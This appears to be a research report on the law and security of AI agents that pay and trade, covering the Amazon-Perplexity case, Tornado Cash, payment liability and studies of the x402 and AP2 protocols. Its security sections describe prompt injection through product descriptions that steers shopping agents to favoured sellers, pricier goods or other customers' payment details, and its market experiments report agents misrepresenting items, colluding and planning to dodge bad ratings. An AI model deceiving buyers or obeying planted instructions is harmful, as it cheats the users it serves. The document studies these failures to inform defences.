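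Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the amended case. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had dismissed part of the case but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

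### What a platform can still do

A platform can enforce its contracts. LinkedIn lost an important ruling under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

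A contract is less useful against a company that never agreed to it. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Amazon's Conditions of Use bind the shopper, not Meta. Yet all of Amazon's published complaints about Muse concern Meta's conduct. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that Muse appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods because they go into secure storage.

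Amazon first asked Meta to remove the Amazon shop from its AI agent, Muse. When Meta declined, Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Shoppers who used Muse saw pop-up messages that it violated Amazon's terms. Amazon's spokesperson argued that food-delivery apps also need a restaurant's consent before they take orders for it. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" service seems inconsistent with that argument, because it included independent shops until they opted out.

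Amazon could not have done this with robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. Amazon used its file to ask about a hundred named agents to stay off the entire site, but a rule must refer to an agent by name, and Meta has published no name for Muse to use in such a rule. Meta says Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Software can also ignore the file, since it is only a request.

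Amazon must therefore have recognised Muse in some other way. Technical blocks do not always last, and Amazon's earlier attempts to block Comet failed before it went to court. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to improve their bot detection and record any attempts to get around it. These records could support later contract or tort claims. They also suggest limiting how quickly an account can make transactions, which would slow down an agent whether or not the shop recognised it.

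None of this gives agents a right to access platforms. The court limited Amazon's use of anti-hacking law against Perplexity. That ruling is much narrower than the delegation principle, which would normally require platforms to admit users' agents.

### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

Amazon knew whom to sue, but the US Treasury had no clear target when it dealt with Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. A user deposits a fixed amount in a shared pool and keeps a secret code. The user can then withdraw the same amount to a new wallet by proving that they hold a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. Outsiders can see the deposits and withdrawals but cannot easily match them.

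In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. But in 2020 its developers had given up the power to change or delete the main pool programs. These "immutable smart contracts" keep running on the blockchain even if their authors or a court want them stopped.

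Six users challenged the sanctions, and on 26 November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allowed the government to block foreign people's "property". The judges reasoned that something is property only if someone can own it, and that an owner can normally keep others out. They found that the immutable contracts were not property because nobody could keep anyone from using them. North Korean hackers could still use the contracts after the sanctions, so the listing mainly stopped people who obeyed the law. The judges acknowledged the danger but said Congress would have to update the law.

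The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The earlier court ruling covered only the immutable contracts and did not stop the government from sanctioning people, companies or wallets that someone controls.

Prosecutors also prosecuted the developers of Tornado Cash. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In New York, prosecutors charged Roman Storm, who had helped build the service and run its website. They argued that he and his partners had profited from it and could have added controls to the parts they still ran. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

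Later that month a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said the department would not approve new charges of this kind against developers when software is truly decentralised, only automates transfers between users and gives no third party control of users' money. A later administration could change this prosecution policy.

An AI agent is easier to stop than an immutable contract because it needs a computer to run on and a model to choose its actions. A court can order a hosting company to switch off the computer, or order Circle to freeze the agent's USDC. The Tornado Cash problem would arise if an agent depended on services that nobody controls. For example, an escrow program with no administrator would keep releasing money to a fraudulent seller even if a court ordered the payments to stop. The court could still act against the seller if someone could find them.

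### Who pays for a bad purchase

The trading firm cannot get out of its $4 purchase just because no human saw it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The firm's agent acted within its $50 budget, so a court would probably hold the firm to the deal unless the seller had deceived it.

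The seller's operator should be responsible for the invented figures for a similar reason. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The decision does not bind other courts, and the customer had the advantage of knowing which company ran the chatbot.

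Having a good claim is different from having an easy way to get the money back. US law gives people who use consumer credit cards several rights that do not exist for a USDC payment:

| What went wrong | Consumer credit card in the US | USDC payment through x402 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the payment details | The cardholder owes at most $50 | The victim has to recover the money from the thief |
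| The user's agent chose badly within its limits | The cardholder usually pays, unless the issuer or shop has promised otherwise | The user pays |
| The seller delivered nothing | The issuer must investigate if the cardholder complains in time | The seller has to agree to a refund, or a court has to order one |
| The seller delivered something worthless | The cardholder may be able to refuse to pay the issuer, generally only for purchases above $50 and made near home | The seller has to agree to a refund, or a court has to order one |

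The $50 threshold in the last row would exclude the lithium report. The law's procedure for billing errors has no such threshold, but it does not cover complaints about the quality of something the buyer accepted. The trading firm would have even fewer legal rights because most of these protections cover only consumers. The firm would depend on the card networks' own rules, which let banks dispute a charge when goods do not match their description.

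No court seems to have settled when a debit card payment made by an AI agent counts as "unauthorised". Under US law, a payment is generally not unauthorised if the customer gave another person the means to make it. A bank could argue that a customer who gives an agent their card details has authorised whatever it buys. But if an agent is a tool and not a person, as the Ninth Circuit said under a different law, that rule does not clearly apply. The bank might then argue that the customer made the payment personally, while the customer might argue that nobody authorised it.

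It is also unclear how far these rules cover stablecoins. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating some stablecoin accounts like bank accounts, which would have given consumers rights against unauthorised transfers. It withdrew the proposal that May. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law signed in July 2025, requires issuers to exchange their tokens for dollars but does not entitle buyers to a refund when a seller cheats them.

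In the European Union, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer is liable for at most €50 of the loss unless they were grossly negligent or dishonest. As in the US, this does not cover a bad purchase that the customer authorised. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as losses from trading on false lithium prices.

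### Who has to identify customers and report suspicious payments

A buyer needs a seller's name to recover money from them. Anti-money-laundering laws require financial businesses to collect their customers' names, but the laws don't cover everyone who handles a payment. In the US, banks and "money transmitters" must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Money transmitters include exchanges and other companies that hold customers' cryptocurrency.

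The GENIUS Act imposes similar duties on stablecoin issuers and requires them to be technically able to block or freeze payments. It takes effect by 18 January 2027. Circle would not normally have to identify sellers who never exchange their USDC with it, because they are not its customers.

Guidance published in 2019 by FinCEN, the US agency in charge of these rules, makes control of the money the main test of whether a wallet company is a money transmitter. A company that holds its users' keys and sends payments for them is a money transmitter, but one that only supplies wallet software, or holds a second key just to confirm payments, is not. By this test, a company that holds a budget for a user's agent and spends it would probably have to identify the user, but a developer who supplies an agent with a self-controlled wallet probably would not.

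An x402 facilitator is harder to classify. It submits payments but never holds the money, which suggests that it is not a money transmitter. Storm's conviction shows that lack of custody may not protect someone who knowingly helps move criminal funds, although a jury's verdict does not set a precedent. Coinbase already screens payments that go through its facilitator. A small facilitator that does not check identities could not be sure that this is legal.

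US money transmitters generally have to report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more and pass on the sender's details with transfers of $3,000 or more. At $4 each, a seller would have to make 500 sales to reach $2,000. A transmitter can add up related payments only if it can tell they are related. A seller with 100 wallets could collect $40,000 with only $400 in each.

In the EU, issuers of stablecoins tied to a single currency must be banks or licensed electronic-money institutions, and exchanges and custodial wallet companies also need a licence. These companies must attach information about the sender and recipient to cryptocurrency transfers of any size. When a customer transfers more than €1,000 between their account and their own private wallet, the company must check that the customer controls the wallet. These rules don't cover transfers between two private wallets if no licensed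 company takes part, so the trading firm could pay the seller directly without anyone having to identify either of them.

### Singapore's framework and US agent standards

Few governments have written guidance specifically for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but it states that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even when they buy those agents from a supplier.

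Under the framework, organisations should assess the risks before they deploy an agent and limit which tools and data it can use. They should require human approval for actions with serious consequences and watch for "automation bias", the tendency to approve whatever a usually reliable system suggests. They should also test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do and what remains the users' responsibility.

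For the trading firm, this might mean letting the agent spend $4 on data by itself but requiring a person to approve any trade based on that data. That approval step could have prevented the trading loss, which was much larger than the price of the data. The framework would also make the organisation behind the seller's agent responsible for checking the agent's reports, but the framework cannot help much if that organisation ignores voluntary guidance or nobody can identify it. It also does not settle how a court should divide a loss between the company that made a faulty agent and the one that used it.

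In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards and open protocols for agents, and research into their security and identity. NIST does not license agents or decide who pays for their mistakes. In a related paper, it asked how organisations could use existing identity standards to show which agent took an action and who authorised it. The paper focuses on agents that organisations run in their own systems, where they already know who deployed them. A firm trading with a stranger's agent needs the same information, but no US standard yet requires the stranger to provide it.

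## Security tests of agent payment protocols

Knowing who runs a stranger's agent would not protect the trading firm from faulty payment software, or from a web page that misleads the firm's own agent. Researchers have tested for these problems in x402, which lets an agent pay without an account, and in AP2, Google's protocol for recording what a user authorised. They found serious weaknesses in both protocols. The tests therefore give no evidence that Google's backing has made AP2 safer.

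The weaknesses come from three sources. A protocol can lack a check that everything built on it needs. The software that implements the protocol can get a check wrong. Or the protocol and the software can both work as designed while the agent relies on false information it has read. The x402 studies mostly found the first two kinds of weakness, and the AP2 studies mostly found the third.

### x402: sellers who deliver without being paid

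Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, tested x402 against five guarantees:

1. Every delivery matches a real payment to the seller.
2. The payment covers the price.
3. The payment buys only the item it was made for.
4. Each payment authorisation works only once.
5. The seller does not start expensive work until the money is confirmed or locked.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts and services, but used Coinbase's official software and live facilitator. They also tested an AI service built with tools from Thirdweb, a blockchain software company.

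| Guarantee that failed | Result | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| A payment buys only the item it was made for | In all 100 rounds, a payment for one item unlocked another at the same price | The protocol |
| An authorisation works only once | In 6% of 50 rounds, the seller delivered twice and received one payment | The software kits |
| The payment covers the price | The seller answered 50 requests for AI text and received payment for 4 | The protocol's option for usage-based pricing |
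| Expensive work waits for secure payment | The seller answered 50 requests and received payment for 5 | The default settings of the seller's service |

The first failure occurs because the buyer's signature covers the amount and the recipient but not the item. A seller's software could still check the item, but none of Coinbase's four official kits, each for a different programming language, did so reliably. The seller receives the right price, so harm is possible only when equally priced items differ in another way, such as when one has sold out or is reserved for certain customers. Of 868 websites in Coinbase's catalogue, 38% offered several items at the same price. Ling and colleagues did not attack those sites, so some may have their own protections.

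The other three failures cost the seller money. In the test with four payments, the seller delivered text worth about 4.7 cents and received about a tenth of a cent. Sellers of AI text pay for the computing, so losses like this would add up over thousands of requests. Nobody knows how often this happens, because an unpaid delivery leaves no payment on the ledger. Ling and colleagues cite one developer's report that four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment.

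Another problem would remain even if the software were perfect. Many AI models write hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and the seller pays to produce both. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller anything from *C*min to *C*max, and the seller sets a price *P* by looking only at the visible part. Then:

(*P* / *C*min) × (*C*max / *P*) = *C*max / *C*min

If a seller charges a single price for all requests, buyers with cheap requests overpay, and expensive requests cost the seller more than the price. Lowering the price reduces the overpayment but increases the seller's loss on expensive requests, and raising it does the reverse. If costs range from $0.01 to $0.16, the best compromise is $0.04. At that price, a buyer with the cheapest request pays four times its cost, and the seller recovers only a quarter of the cost of the most expensive one. A company platform that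 priced answers this way would have the same problem. Charging for the hidden reasoning would solve it, but buyers would have to trust the seller's count.

Ling and colleagues reported the four failures in the table to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. The only repair they describe is a partial one from March 2026, when x402's developers added a two-minute memory of recent payments on Solana, another blockchain, to stop a seller from accepting the same payment twice. Ling and colleagues propose a similar protection for Base and other Ethereum-type networks. They also built a hardened system that blocked every attack in 500 trials and added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request. This system does not fix the first failure, because that fix requires a change in what the buyer signs.

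### Faults in the services that handle x402 payments

Facilitators are companies or projects that many sellers share, and some keep their code secret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, tested 15 facilitators from the outside by sending test payments and examining the replies and the ledger. The 15 handled 99% of the x402 transactions in the study, and each broke at least one of eight security rules.

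The researchers counted 31 vulnerabilities. They demonstrated two that gave buyers free access, three that made a facilitator pay for unnecessary work on the blockchain, and one that could have let an outsider take a facilitator's money. The other 25 are less certain, because confirming them could have meant taking goods from real sellers without paying or disrupting live services.

Wang and colleagues reported their findings in January 2026 to 14 of the 15 facilitators; the other offered no private way to report a vulnerability. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and a smaller facilitator called Mogami had confirmed six vulnerabilities between them and fixed some of them. The published results identify facilitators only by number, so readers cannot tell whether Coinbase did better than its smaller competitors.

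*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that buyers can also lose money. On a test network, an outsider could trigger a buyer's payment early, after which the seller refused to deliver. The researchers also found a live service that accepted a single payment 248 times. They found 11 vulnerabilities across the three software kits and four live services they reviewed, and told Coinbase about problems with payments and with its catalogue.

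### AP2: valid signatures on the wrong purchase

AP2's designers do not assume that agents are trustworthy. They consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, so they rely on limits in the signed mandates to contain the damage.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping system using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and invented customer data. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes 30 times. In ten ordinary runs, its recommendations were reasonable. In ten more, a seller had hidden an instruction in a product description, and the agent ranked that seller's product first every time. Six of those rankings clearly contradicted the user's request.

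In the last ten runs, a malicious user tried to make the agent reveal another customer's data and succeeded in two. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 51%.

AP2 did not uphold its guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. Its signatures remained valid, since they show that nobody altered the purchase after approval, but they don't show that the agent chose well. The loss would fall on the shopper who bought the wrong shoes or the customer whose data leaked. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering the text that agents read and checking data requests outside the model. They report no fix by Google.

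A larger study used Google's own sample code without changing it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested what a dishonest seller could achieve through product descriptions alone:

- In 90% of 50 attempts, the agent requested another customer's payment details.
- In 56% of 50 attempts, it put together a basket that did not match the products and prices on display.
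- In 73% of 90 attempts, it recommended a more expensive product because of a false claim, for example that the cheaper one had been discontinued.

The researchers improved the wording over three rounds. The first two rates come from the third round. In the first round, those rates were 32% and 14%.

The false claim is harder to defend against because it contains no instruction for the model to reject. It also worked on Google's released consumer assistant. The assistant recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the claim on a web page, but ignored the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it in directly.

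Switching models can make the false claims much less likely to succeed. They succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time on 17 Google models and 41% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude sometimes asked the seller whether the cheaper product was available. Price and general ability did not reliably predict resistance, since Google's Pro models did worse than some of its cheaper ones.

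AP2 does not cause this weakness, which also appears in other systems. Louck and colleagues tested a false claim on uAgents, a public framework for building agents, and it succeeded in 30 of 30 trials. On CoralOS, where a coordinator chooses among agents in a marketplace, it succeeded in 29 of 30. Without the claim, neither system chose the more expensive product in any of 30 trials. Open catalogues have a similar problem. When Li and colleagues simulated agents choosing from a catalogue like Coinbase's, the agents chose a single service with a manipulated description 71.8% of the time.

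### How much spending limits help

Google's sample code for purchases made without a person present includes a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. The sample for purchases with a person present, which Louck and colleagues attacked, leaves both empty. They checked what these limits would have stopped across 27 models. The payee list would have blocked all 634 payments redirected to an attacker, and a tight maximum would have blocked all 534 inflated prices. The maximum would have missed all 597 baskets with an unwanted extra, because the extra did not change the total. Comparing the basket with the products on display would catch these extras.

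The comparisons between basket and display caught none of the 68 examined cases in which a false claim had persuaded the agent to choose a more expensive product, because the basket contained a real product at its advertised price. The researchers therefore added a rule that prompts the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. The rule flagged all 68 cases, but it also interrupted every legitimate premium purchase for which the user had not set a budget.

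If the user sets a budget, any purchase within it counts as approved under the rule. The trading firm gave its agent $50, so it would get no warning if a false claim led the agent to buy a $40 lithium report instead of a $4 one.

Google accepted the report about leaked payment details as a moderate-severity bug but had not fixed it when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper in September 2026. The findings about false claims were still under review.

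### What developers report and repair

Public bug reports show which problems developers notice outside these experiments. Jin and colleagues searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects that combine AI agents with blockchains. They collected 2,275 reports from 117 projects and found that 377 of them, from 75 projects, described one of seven kinds of engineering problem.

Missing security controls were the most common problem, with 118 issues. Poor documentation and trouble installing or building the software came next, with 72 each. In one project, an agent could run any command on the computer. Another wrote secret access keys into its activity log. These issues describe missing protections and do not necessarily involve an attack.

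Only nine issues concerned payment settlement, but one resembled the failures in the x402 tests. A project called Bindu saved finished work as complete even when the payment had failed. Its developers fixed this by collecting the payment before starting the work.

One issue had disappeared by the time the researchers looked for responses. Of the other 376, 205 received a substantive response, such as a code change, a diagnosis or useful advice. Another 82 received only administrative attention, such as a label or closure, and 78 received no visible response. Security issues received substantive responses less often than average (55 of 117), and only one of the nine payment issues received one.

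These figures are approximate because AI models classified the issues and the responses. Two models agreed on the type of response for 76% of issues, and a third settled the disagreements. Developers may also have fixed some security problems privately. Even so, open code does not ensure that anyone will fix a fault once it is public.

### Why the comparison is uneven

A large company backs AP2, but the protocol's specification and sample code are public, so outsiders could test them. None of these studies tested Visa's or Mastercard's agent payment schemes. The two companies can test their schemes privately and decide what to publish, so a lack of published flaws could mean that the schemes are secure or that few outsiders have looked. Wang and colleagues showed that researchers can learn a lot about closed services by sending them test payments, but a researcher needs Visa's approval to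 connect an agent to its scheme.

The success rates for x402 and AP2 are not comparable. A 90% rate for obtaining payment details through a shopping agent and a 6% rate for duplicate deliveries measure different harms under different conditions. The x402 tests mostly examined whether a dishonest buyer could cheat a seller, while the AP2 tests mostly examined whether a dishonest seller could mislead a buyer's agent. A fair comparison would require running the same attacks, with the same model, on an open network and on a card network.

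### Which failures a gatekeeper could prevent

A company that controls access could do most about faulty implementations. The automated tests by Wang and colleagues take less than ten minutes per facilitator, so the company could require a service to pass them before admitting it and repeat them after each update. On an open network, anyone could run such tests and publish the results, but sellers could ignore them.

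When a protocol has a flaw, a company that controls access can require everyone to adopt the corrected version. The x402 Foundation can publish a correction but cannot make sellers install it. A dominant facilitator has more influence over sellers. Ling and colleagues found that one system settled payments for 195 of 263 active sellers on Base, so its operator could push most of them to upgrade by refusing the old format. A fault in that system would also affect most of them, and Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 7% of sellers used more than one facilitator.

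Gatekeepers have a harder time protecting agents from deception. In the tests by Louck and colleagues, the dishonest seller had already joined the marketplace and proved its identity. A marketplace with its own stock records could check whether a product had been discontinued, but claims about forecasts would be harder to check. The marketplace could also remove a seller who lied.

A gatekeeper could also admit only agents that resist misleading text. Louck and colleagues have published 1,544 test cases for this purpose, and running the main set of 1,440 on eight models cost them $7.35. But developers could train their models to pass these cases without making the models harder to fool in general, so a gatekeeper would need to keep some tests secret. The trading firm could run the public tests itself and choose a model that does well, whether its agent buys through a card network or x402.

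## Experiments in which AI agents trade with one another

Most of the tests of x402 and AP2 had one attacker target one agent or service. In market experiments, many agents buy from and sell to one another, and researchers change the rules to see the effects. The researchers also know things that the operator of a real marketplace often doesn't, such as whether a seller owns the phone it has listed.

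No published experiment seems to have compared a market that a company controls with one that anyone can join. In all the experiments below, one organisation ran the market and could see everything the agents did. The results therefore show what monitoring and rules achieve when somebody has full control. An open network would need another way to enforce the same rules.

### A second-hand market that logs every action

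*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace for second-hand goods, similar to Facebook Marketplace. (This team is different from the Wang and colleagues who tested x402 facilitators.) The paper calls the market "decentralized" in the sense that individuals trade with one another instead of buying from a shop. A central platform still stores every listing, message and offer, and logs every action, including those it blocks.

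The researchers ran three markets for 30 simulated days. Each market had 100 agents, all using the same AI model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini). Each agent started with a few items taken from real eBay listings, a type of product to buy, a maximum price to pay and a minimum price to accept. The researchers instructed the agents to pursue their users' interests, list only items they owned and describe them truthfully.

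The researchers then copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran the copies for seven more days. In each copy, the model under test controlled 20 of the 100 agents, which received one of three sets of instructions:

- **Ordinary:** the same instructions as before.
- **Deadline:** the ordinary instructions, plus targets of three sales within five days and two purchases within three days.
- **Adversarial:** the ordinary instructions, plus orders to get money out of other agents, for example by listing items they did not own or overstating an item's condition.

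The experiment had 45 runs, one for each combination of five models, three markets and three sets of instructions. The table shows how many of the deals the tested sellers agreed to were "bad sales", meaning that the platform recorded the sale as complete although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated.

| Model | Ordinary | Deadline | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
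| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 11.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 13.8% | 33.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, 126 of the 141 bad sales were of items the seller had already sold to someone else. In 13 others, the seller had never had the item, and in two it overstated the item's condition. In one market, an agent sold a wall charger during the first 30 days. After GPT-5.4-mini took over that agent, it listed the charger again and made deals with three more buyers. The platform recorded all three deals as complete.

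The double sales look more like poor record-keeping than fraud. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, and it did not clearly show sellers which items they had already promised or sold. Fixing both problems could prevent many double sales without anyone judging a seller's honesty.

Deadlines increased trading but not the share of bad sales. Agreed deals involving a tested agent rose from 1,457 to 1,921. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, and they increased for every model.

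Adversarial instructions more than doubled the share of bad sales, but the effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 tried to overstate an item's condition 677 times, compared with twice under ordinary instructions, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed its behaviour. A GPT-OSS-120B agent described a vacuum cleaner as "phantom" in its recorded reasoning, listed it as like new and accepted an offer of $150. An operator who wants to cheat can choose a willing model, so the 55.5% for GPT-5.4 may reflect that threat better than the average does.

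Cheating also appeared to increase earnings. Average simulated earnings rose from $20 per tested agent per week under ordinary instructions to $33 under adversarial ones, mostly through sales of items the sellers had never had. But these figures include sales that a real buyer might have refused after seeing the item. When Wang and colleagues assumed that buyers who inspected an item would notice a problem and refuse to pay, earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under adversarial ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The original increase was also statistically indistinguishable from zero without a rule that excluded items with implausibly high recorded costs.

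These percentages are not estimates of fraud on real platforms. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, and every run of a given market tested the same 20 agents.

### Why the log did not prevent bad sales

The platform recorded what each seller owned and each item's condition when it entered the market, but buyers could not see these records. Buyers could inspect an item when they met the seller, but the inspection tool returned the quality figure stored with the seller's own listing. In 16,357 of 16,396 inspections, the figure matched the condition the seller had claimed.

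During the seven-day runs, the platform also checked sellers' inventories and saved 2,319 warnings, but it showed none of them to buyers. Of the 881 deals that involved a tested agent and had a warning, 843 went through. In the adversarial runs, buyers cancelled 31 of the 38 deals in which an inspection showed them a worse condition than the seller had claimed. This sample is small, but it suggests that showing buyers the warnings would have prevented many bad sales.

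A complete log helped the researchers find the bad sales afterwards, but it did not protect anyone unless somebody used the information in time.

Blocking false listings automatically was also difficult. In the 30-day markets, the platform compared the title of each new listing with the seller's inventory and blocked listings that failed the check. This stopped only 26 of 318 attempts to list an item the seller did not have at the time. If the check is crude, controlling what sellers can list does not guarantee the fraud filtering that supporters of gatekeepers hope for.

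A public ledger would record only the payment for the vacuum cleaner, which is much less evidence than this platform had. The lithium report would be harder to judge than a used phone, even on a company platform. The researchers had set the condition of every phone, so they knew it, but a platform's operator would have to find out the true lithium prices.

### Written principles and enforced rules

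Sellers who collude have no reason to report one another, and their customers may not notice. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written principles or enforced rules could stop agents from dividing up a market.

Two AI agents ran competing firms that sold the same two goods. In each round, the agents chose how much of each good to produce, without communicating directly. The price of a good fell as the firms produced more of it:

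*P* = *α* − *Q* / *β*

Here *P* is the price, *Q* is the firms' combined output of that good, and *α* and *β* are fixed numbers that describe demand. This experiment was meant to replicate an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which *α* was 100 and *β* was 2, so a combined output of 80 gave a price of 60 and a combined output of 40 gave a price of 80. If each firm concentrates on one good and leaves the other to its rival, both can keep output low and prices high.

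The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The score depended on how much the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with what two competing firms would choose. Three AI models in six pairings produced 90 runs under each of three conditions:

| | No governance | Written principles in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
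| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Written principles that forbade collusion made little difference overall. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average score even rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The researchers enforced the rules with a separate program that contained no AI model. The program checked the firms' output for warning signs, such as one firm dominating a good. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and could then suspend it for several rounds. A firm could reduce its penalties by returning to competitive behaviour. Each round, the agents received a notice of their status and the penalties they faced.

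As with validators' deposits, punishment deters collusion only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the extra profit. The threat of punishment alone did not make the agents comply from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

The measured drop in collusion may overstate the real improvement, because the program punished firms for specialising and for dominating a good, the same two patterns the researchers used to measure collusion. The agents could have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. Profits fell by about a sixth, which is consistent with more competition, but fines may explain part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

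### Who could enforce such rules on an open network

The enforcement program could read each firm's output, knew which firm each agent belonged to, and could take money from the firm or stop it from trading. An open network would probably have to divide these jobs among several parties:

| Job | In the experiment | On an open network |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what firms do | The program read their output directly | Firms would have to report their output, or someone would have to estimate it from payments and public offers |
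| Knowing who the firms are | The simulation had two known firms | An identity service would have to check whether one operator was using several wallets |
| Collecting fines | The program deducted them from profits | Firms would have to leave deposits that a blockchain program or an arbitrator could take |
| Suspending a firm | The program set its output to zero | Catalogues, facilitators and buyers would each have to refuse to deal with it |

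Parts of this experiment's design would suit an open network. The rules were in a published file, and the program kept a permanent log of every penalty, so anyone could check whether it had followed the rules.

The experiment also kept the same two firms in the market throughout. On an open network, a firm that had been fined could abandon its wallet and return under another name. Buyers could deal only with firms that had left a deposit, but they would need to know that collusion was costing them money.

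A company platform could do all four jobs itself, but it might not want to if it earned commission on the higher prices.

### Deposits that compensate cheated buyers

Deposits can also discourage individual sellers from lying. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop in which all buyers and sellers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Sellers decided whether to make high- or low-quality products and how to advertise them. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, then rated the seller good or bad.

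In one version of the market, ratings were the only protection. In the other, sellers could also attach a "warrant" to a product, which is a deposit that goes to the buyer if the advertised quality turns out to be false. The platform fixed all prices, so the profit on each item was:

- $4 for an honest sale of a high-quality product
- $1 for an honest sale of a low-quality product
- $6 for a low-quality product sold as high-quality, which left the buyer $4 worse off

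The deposit on a product advertised as high-quality was $8, and a buyer paid $1 to challenge the seller's claim. If *q* is the probability that a cheated buyer makes a challenge, a seller who cheats with a warrant can expect to earn 6 − 8*q* dollars. This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale when *q* is above one quarter. Deposits can therefore deter cheating even if most cheated buyers never challenge the seller. A seller could avoid risking the deposit by not offering a warrant, but buyers would see that the warrant was missing.

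Adding warrants reduced misrepresented sales from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Buyers' total gains almost doubled. Sellers' profits rose by nearly a third, partly because buyers bought more.

Warrants were less effective when the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war. In these runs, there were 8.0 misrepresented sales with warrants and 9.8 without. Prices stayed fixed, so only the messages could have changed the sellers' behaviour. The result is hard to interpret because cheating under ratings alone was much rarer than in the main experiment. Sellers in the price-war runs could communicate with one another, which may explain why they cheated less. The researchers ran each condition only five times.

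Sellers also answered questions about their plans before each decision. In the market with ratings alone, every seller planned to exploit the end of the simulation, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. The rate of planning to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity was 63.4%.

A deposit still works if the seller changes its name, because the seller would leave the money behind. An open market could therefore use deposits without knowing who its sellers are, which is an important advantage over ratings. But someone would still have to decide whether a seller lied, whereas the experiment's software always had that information. A larger deposit would give the buyer of a $4 report more reason to check the figures, but it would also tie up more of an honest seller's money.

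### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace may have no affordable way to check which claims are true, so *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a penalty that depends only on buyers' complaints.

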